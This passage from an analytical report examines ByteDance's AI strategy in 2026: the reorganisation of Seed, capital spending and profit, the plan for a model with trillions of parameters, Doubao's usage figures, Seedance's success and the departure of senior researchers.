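Zhu expected distilled data to become less valuable. Models now write out much of their reasoning in words, which a rival can copy if it obtains them. He thought more of this reasoning would take place in latent space, the model's internal numbers, and that the remaining text would be odd and hard to read. Seed has worked on such methods itself, including Recycler, an experimental design that reuses a model's internal states so that less information is lost in turning them into words.

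This forecast may well be right, but it is a stronger argument against relying on distillation for years than against using it now. It also applies less to open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can inspect its internal states.

Zhu gave more weight to his other argument, that adding distilled data in post-training improves a model so much that the team can no longer tell how good its pre-training was. For example, if Seed changes its pre-training data and the finished model gets better at mathematics, the improvement may have come from a rival's solutions that the model also learned from. Deng and Zhang add that a team that does not know how the distilled data was made cannot learn to make such data itself.

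A careful team could reduce this problem by testing the model before adding any distilled data. Seed can measure pre-training loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text, without any post-training, and Zhu said this loss had fallen fairly quickly in 2026. But a lower loss does not show exactly which skills a model will end up with, so distillation would still hide some useful information.

Zhu's reasoning also explains why Seed may distil its own models, since it knows how it made them. It also helps explain the "technical foundations" that Liang mentioned in August. But Zhu spoke four months after the dispute began, so his arguments cannot establish which reasons mattered most to Zhang in July.

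He linked the ban to ByteDance's choice not to invest in other developers of general-purpose models, so that it can concentrate its computing power and data on a much larger model of its own. He admitted that the company was not certain it would become a leader in the field, and that failure could have serious consequences for it.

### What AGI means in these statements

In August, Liang described AGI both as something to believe in and as a distant result that good foundations would help bring about. No available account gives his definition of it. The closest is his principle of "height first", which concerns creating additional value for society, but many products far short of AGI could do that.

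In December, Zhu said that AI had gone from gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad to solving the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in little more than a year. He compared the current wave in importance to the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries. But he said AGI was still in its "prologue", so he evidently means more by the term than exceptional ability in mathematics.

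No account gives a date by which Liang expects AGI. Zhang's estimate of 2029 or 2030 at the earliest was for catching up with the frontier, which is a different goal. ByteDance could catch up before anyone builds AGI, or another company could build AGI first.

The accounts also contain no remarks by Liang on the dangers of AGI. In January he said that ByteDance had to earn public trust, take regulators' concerns seriously and protect users' data and privacy, but any large internet company might acknowledge these duties. The risk Zhu discussed was that ByteDance would fall behind. Liang may have defined AGI, said when he expected it or discussed its dangers in remarks that nobody has reported.

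## What ByteDance reorganised, spent and achieved

ByteDance has reorganised its AI work several times since 2023. It first set up new departments so that AI would no longer be a service for older products. From 2025, and especially in the summer of 2026, it merged teams whose work had come to overlap. Meanwhile, its spending rose steeply and Doubao gained users, but its language models fell behind those of much smaller Chinese companies.

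### From the AI Lab to Seed

ByteDance created two AI departments at the end of 2023, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全一级部门，王赢磊任负责人* (2026). One was Seed, and the other was Flow, which builds products such as Doubao using Seed's models. Both are first-level departments, the same rank as Douyin. Unlike the older AI Lab, Seed could work on general-purpose models without first having to improve a news feed.

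According to a Tech商业 commentary, *字节Seed大重组* (2026), Seed's first head, Zhu Wenjia, reported to Liang. If that is right, the "top management" above Seed originally meant the chief executive. After Wu Yonghui arrived in early 2025, Zhu kept the applied work, so Seed had two leaders until Zhu began reporting to Wu that October. ByteDance also merged its other research organisation, the AI Lab, into Seed in 2025.

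In early 2025 Seed set up Seed Edge, a group for long-term research. Its members have no performance reviews and no OKRs ("objectives and key results"), which ByteDance teams normally set themselves. Zhu said the aim was to protect long-term exploration. Researchers reviewed every six months have good reason to avoid projects that may take three years.

Seed Edge's notable work includes Ouro, a language model released in October 2025 that runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation without having more parameters. 邓 and 张 note that, almost a year later, reports said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar design. That is encouraging, but nobody can tell whether the same researchers would have developed Ouro under ordinary reviews.

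Seed's staff also have their own share incentives, known as "Doubao shares". These presumably tie their rewards more closely to AI than ordinary ByteDance shares would, since the value of ordinary shares also depends on advertising and e-commerce.

### The merger of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 ByteDance split up Feishu, which Liang had made a separate business unit in 2021. Feishu's product team joined Doubao's under Zhao Qi. Its marketing and sales staff joined Volcano Engine's in a new organisation, led by Tan Dai, that sells AI models and office software to companies. TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026) reports that the aim was closer collaboration on workplace products. The Feishu team had already done much of the work on a business edition of Doubao, which some Feishu customers were testing.

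Zhang gave Seed a further reason that month, saying that programming was a key direction for AI and that ByteDance could build an advantage in computing power and data only by combining the resources of Volcano Engine, Feishu and Doubao. 晚点 LatePost reported his remarks in *“大力出奇迹”！报道：字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，争取领先位置*, an August 2026 article that relies largely on unnamed insiders. The link to data is fairly direct, because people who use a model for real work show its developers where it fails.

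In November ByteDance moved another part of Volcano Engine. The engineers behind Volcano Ark, the platform through which customers use ByteDance's models, joined Seed, the division that trains those models. The sales staff stayed where they were. The engineers' head, Wu Di, now reports to Xiang Liang of Seed and keeps Tan Dai informed, according to DoNews's *字节组织架构新调整* (2026).

### Seed's new departments

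Seed used to organise much of its research by type of data. The teams for text, code, images and speech each had their own people for data and post-training. This helped ByteDance catch up quickly in many areas at once, but the teams began to duplicate each other's work. In August 2026 Seed instead created four departments based on stages of training and types of product, and in October it added a fifth for safety.

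| Department | Head | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Data for pre-training, across text, code, images and speech |
| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Raising the models' general ability through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Agents and models for business use |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Conversational models for consumers |
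| Model-Alignment & Preparedness | Yan Lin | Safety and alignment |

All five heads report to Wu, including Zhu, who once ran the whole of Seed.

The August announcement described merging similar work and reducing "overlap", according to 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*. Another reason was that even ByteDance no longer had enough computing power for so many lines of research at once. Its leaders also pushed Seed to give up "horse racing", the company's habit of having several teams work on the same problem and backing the winner. ByteDance found Douyin that way in 2016, when it launched three short-video apps. The method works well for apps, which are cheap to build, but a second attempt at a very large model can cost as much as the first.

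### The data and safety departments

The AI data and safety department, which the Chinese press first reported on 11 August 2026, is a different organisation. It ranks alongside Seed, and Wang Yinglei, who previously ran TikTok's livestreaming and platform responsibility work, heads it. ByteDance began assembling it in June from several existing groups, including a global data team formed in 2023.

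Despite the department's name, most of its known work is supplying data. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) lists finding data, generating synthetic data, cleaning it, setting standards and checking quality. 字母榜's *字节AI数据部门“升咖”，但还是没有交给科学家* (2026) compares the department to a manufacturer's supply chain, in which researchers say what data a model lacks and the data team buys or makes it. The team also has to deal with copyright, privacy and security, but none of this work amounts to a programme on the risks of AGI.

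字母榜 asks why ByteDance chose a manager from TikTok over a model researcher. The reason may be that buying and labelling data on this scale largely involves managing people and suppliers. The evaluation team for Seedance's data alone reportedly had about a thousand people. It is less clear how the department will divide work with Seed's own Pretrain Data team. Both clean and synthesise data, so ByteDance could end up with the kind of overlap it was trying to remove.

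According to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), Seed's Model-Alignment & Preparedness department is responsible for managing risks from dangerous capabilities, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will also write specifications for how models should behave, test their safety, train them accordingly and keep agents within the limits that people have authorised. Some of its staff come from an existing Responsible AI team. Seed plans to work more with outside evaluators, whose findings would be better evidence of the department's influence than its position in the company.

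### Capital spending

ByteDance does not publish full accounts, so most figures for its spending come from unnamed sources. In *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, Feng (2026) reported on 9 May that the company planned capital expenditure of more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) for 2026, up from 160 billion yuan in a preliminary plan from late 2025. One of Feng's two sources attributed the increase partly to the rising price of memory chips. ByteDance also set aside a larger share of the budget for Chinese chips.

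The same month, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026 and had discussed $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions stayed favourable. The $70 billion would be more than double both the plan in Feng's report and what the company spent in 2025. Bloomberg's figures were only under discussion, whereas Feng's sources described a plan. 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) still described the $70 billion as under consideration on 3 September.

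Even $70 billion would be small compared with the spending of the largest American companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend a combined total of up to $725 billion in 2026, an average of about $181 billion each.

In July ByteDance also sought a $20 billion loan, which it raised to $29.6 billion because banks offered so much. 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026) calls it the company's largest overseas borrowing, with a three-year term that ByteDance can extend to five. The money is mainly for "general corporate purposes", so the whole loan can't be counted as AI spending, and adding it to the capital budget could count the same money twice.

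Spending is a poor measure of progress towards AGI. It shows how much ByteDance is willing to risk, and it pays for more chips, which let Seed train larger models and run more experiments. But ByteDance uses some of those chips to answer users' questions or make videos, which does not necessarily improve its next model. In July, Moonshot AI, which has far less money, released a stronger language model than ByteDance's.

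### Profit

Reports of ByteDance's 2025 profit conflict. Yicai reported in an April 2026 headline that net profit had fallen by more than 70%. 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元* cites people who told The Information that it had risen 27% to $42 billion.

The two reports almost certainly use different measures of profit. If profit was $42 billion after a 27% rise, it was about $33 billion in 2024, and a 70% fall would have left less than $10 billion for 2025. Yet The Information's figures for 2026 imply that ByteDance earned more than $20 billion in the first half of 2025 alone. One report may include one-off costs or changes in the value of the company's shares that the other leaves out. Until ByteDance publishes its accounts, the reported fall in 2025 is not reliable evidence of what AI has cost the company.

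The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* cites three people who said that net profit fell by a single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026, although revenue rose by about 30%. *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (吕, 2026) reports that ByteDance did not comment. The full effect of the spending on profit has probably yet to come, because companies spread the cost of servers and data centres over several years as depreciation.

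### The plan for a much larger model

On 6 August 2026, the day Liang asked staff to accept a temporary lag, 晚点 LatePost reported that ByteDance was discussing a language model with more than 5 trillion parameters. Xiang Liang would lead the project with Shen Ke, who is responsible for pre-training data. The largest Chinese models of known size were Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion.

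A day later the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was already training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. Its three unnamed sources said pre-training usually takes three to six months and that the final size was undecided, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). The reports may describe the same project, but they differ on whether training had started. ByteDance had not responded when 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) compared the two accounts. In December Zhu confirmed only that Seed's next model would be significantly larger.

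Seed's managers hope that a larger model will learn more from rare but valuable examples. Zhu said smaller models do well on routine tasks but struggle with unusual ones, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*. Seed's Seedance 2.0 team had already chosen a much larger model when most of the industry thought extra pre-training would bring little benefit.

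But a language model of this size is a much harder project. Seedance 2.0 has 200 billion parameters and a core team of just over ten algorithm researchers. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need far more data and engineering, and the cooperation of many departments. 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026), a sceptical commentary, cites 2022 research by DeepMind which found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. If the data does not keep up, much of the extra capacity is wasted. Zhang thinks data is what Seed lacks most. One person close to Seed told 晚点 LatePost that the plan was "like a gamble".

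### Doubao's users, tokens and revenue

Doubao had more than 100 million daily users by December 2025, according to a DoNews headline, and more than 200 million by August 2026, according to 晚点 LatePost. During those months, Seed's language models lost ground to their Chinese rivals. People may use an assistant because it is free, convenient or good enough for everyday questions, so its audience can grow without its model getting closer to AGI.

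Developers also measure use in tokens. Doubao's models processed about 120 trillion a day in March 2026 and 180 trillion in June, short of the 250 to 300 trillion ByteDance had planned for. People close to Volcano Engine said that more than half of the tokens came from Seedance and the image model Seedream. When demand from makers of short online dramas levelled off, overall growth slowed. The total therefore depends heavily on customers' demand for video and is a poor measure of how well the language models reason.

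晚点 LatePost puts Volcano Engine's revenue at about 15 billion yuan for 2025 and its internal target for 2026 at more than 40 billion. It estimates that the business has about half of the Chinese market for paid access to models. The 2026 target is only about a fifth of the 200 billion yuan that ByteDance planned to invest that year.

This does not measure profit or loss, because data centres last for years and Volcano Engine also sells other cloud services. A proper measure would compare revenue from models with the cost of training and running them, but ByteDance does not publish that cost. For now, its other businesses are paying for much of the expansion. At the August all-hands meeting, Zhao said he was not worried about the financial return because the potential market was so large, but that revenue still mattered.

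### Seedance and the language models

Seedance is ByteDance's clearest success in AI. 晚点 LatePost reports that Seedance 2.0 was quickly recognised as the world's strongest video model after its release in February 2026. In July ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which can generate 30 seconds of video at once. By early November, revenue from abroad had grown almost fivefold in six months and made up about half of Seedance's total. Liang called Seedance state of the art, which is a company claim, but customers' willingness to pay gives it some support.

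The language models have done worse. Seed 2.0 came out in the same month as Seedance 2.0 to a muted response, while Zhipu's GLM-5 won praise as the first Chinese model to rival Anthropic's Opus series. In August, Seed 2.1 Pro stood 21st in a global ranking that 钛媒体 cites without naming, with Kimi K3 second and Qwen 3.8 Max fourth. The ranking is weak evidence by itself, because rankings test different things and this one can't be identified. But 董 also places ByteDance behind its Chinese rivals in programming and agents, and Zhu admitted in December that Seed was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

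Seed's research record is better than that ranking might suggest. Zhu pointed to VeRL, reinforcement learning software that Seed released publicly in 2024 and other developers now use widely. He also mentioned Hyper-Connections, a design for passing information between a model's layers that DeepSeek later built on. These are the company's own examples, but the work is public, so outsiders can check it. They show that Seed can produce original ideas, though rivals can use them too.

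None of these results directly measures progress towards AGI. Comparisons of reasoning, programming and long tasks come closest because they test what a model can do, and ByteDance is behind on them. Seedance's lead is weaker evidence of progress, since a system can make excellent videos without being able to do most other intellectual work.

### Staff departures

DoNews reported in November 2025 that seven leading researchers had left Seed that year. More than 70 people left in roughly the year to April 2026, and 30 of them joined Tencent to work on AI infrastructure. The 70 departures are about 7% of Seed if it has 1,000 people, or about half that if it has about 2,000, as 钛媒体 reports. It is hard to say whether this is unusual without similar figures for other laboratories.

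Some of those who left were senior. Huang Wenhao, who ran the evaluation of Seed's models, had left by October 2026. Zhou Chang had taken over image and video generation in 2025, and in June 2026 ByteDance gave him robotics as well. He had built his position on a team working on models that understand images, but two months later the reorganisation moved that team into the data department. By November he had left too, and Zeng Yan, the Seedance researcher who had argued for the larger video model, had taken over much of his work.

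ByteDance has also hired Guo Daya, a leading researcher from DeepSeek. Zhang recruited him personally, and Seed put him in charge of improving its models' programming ability.
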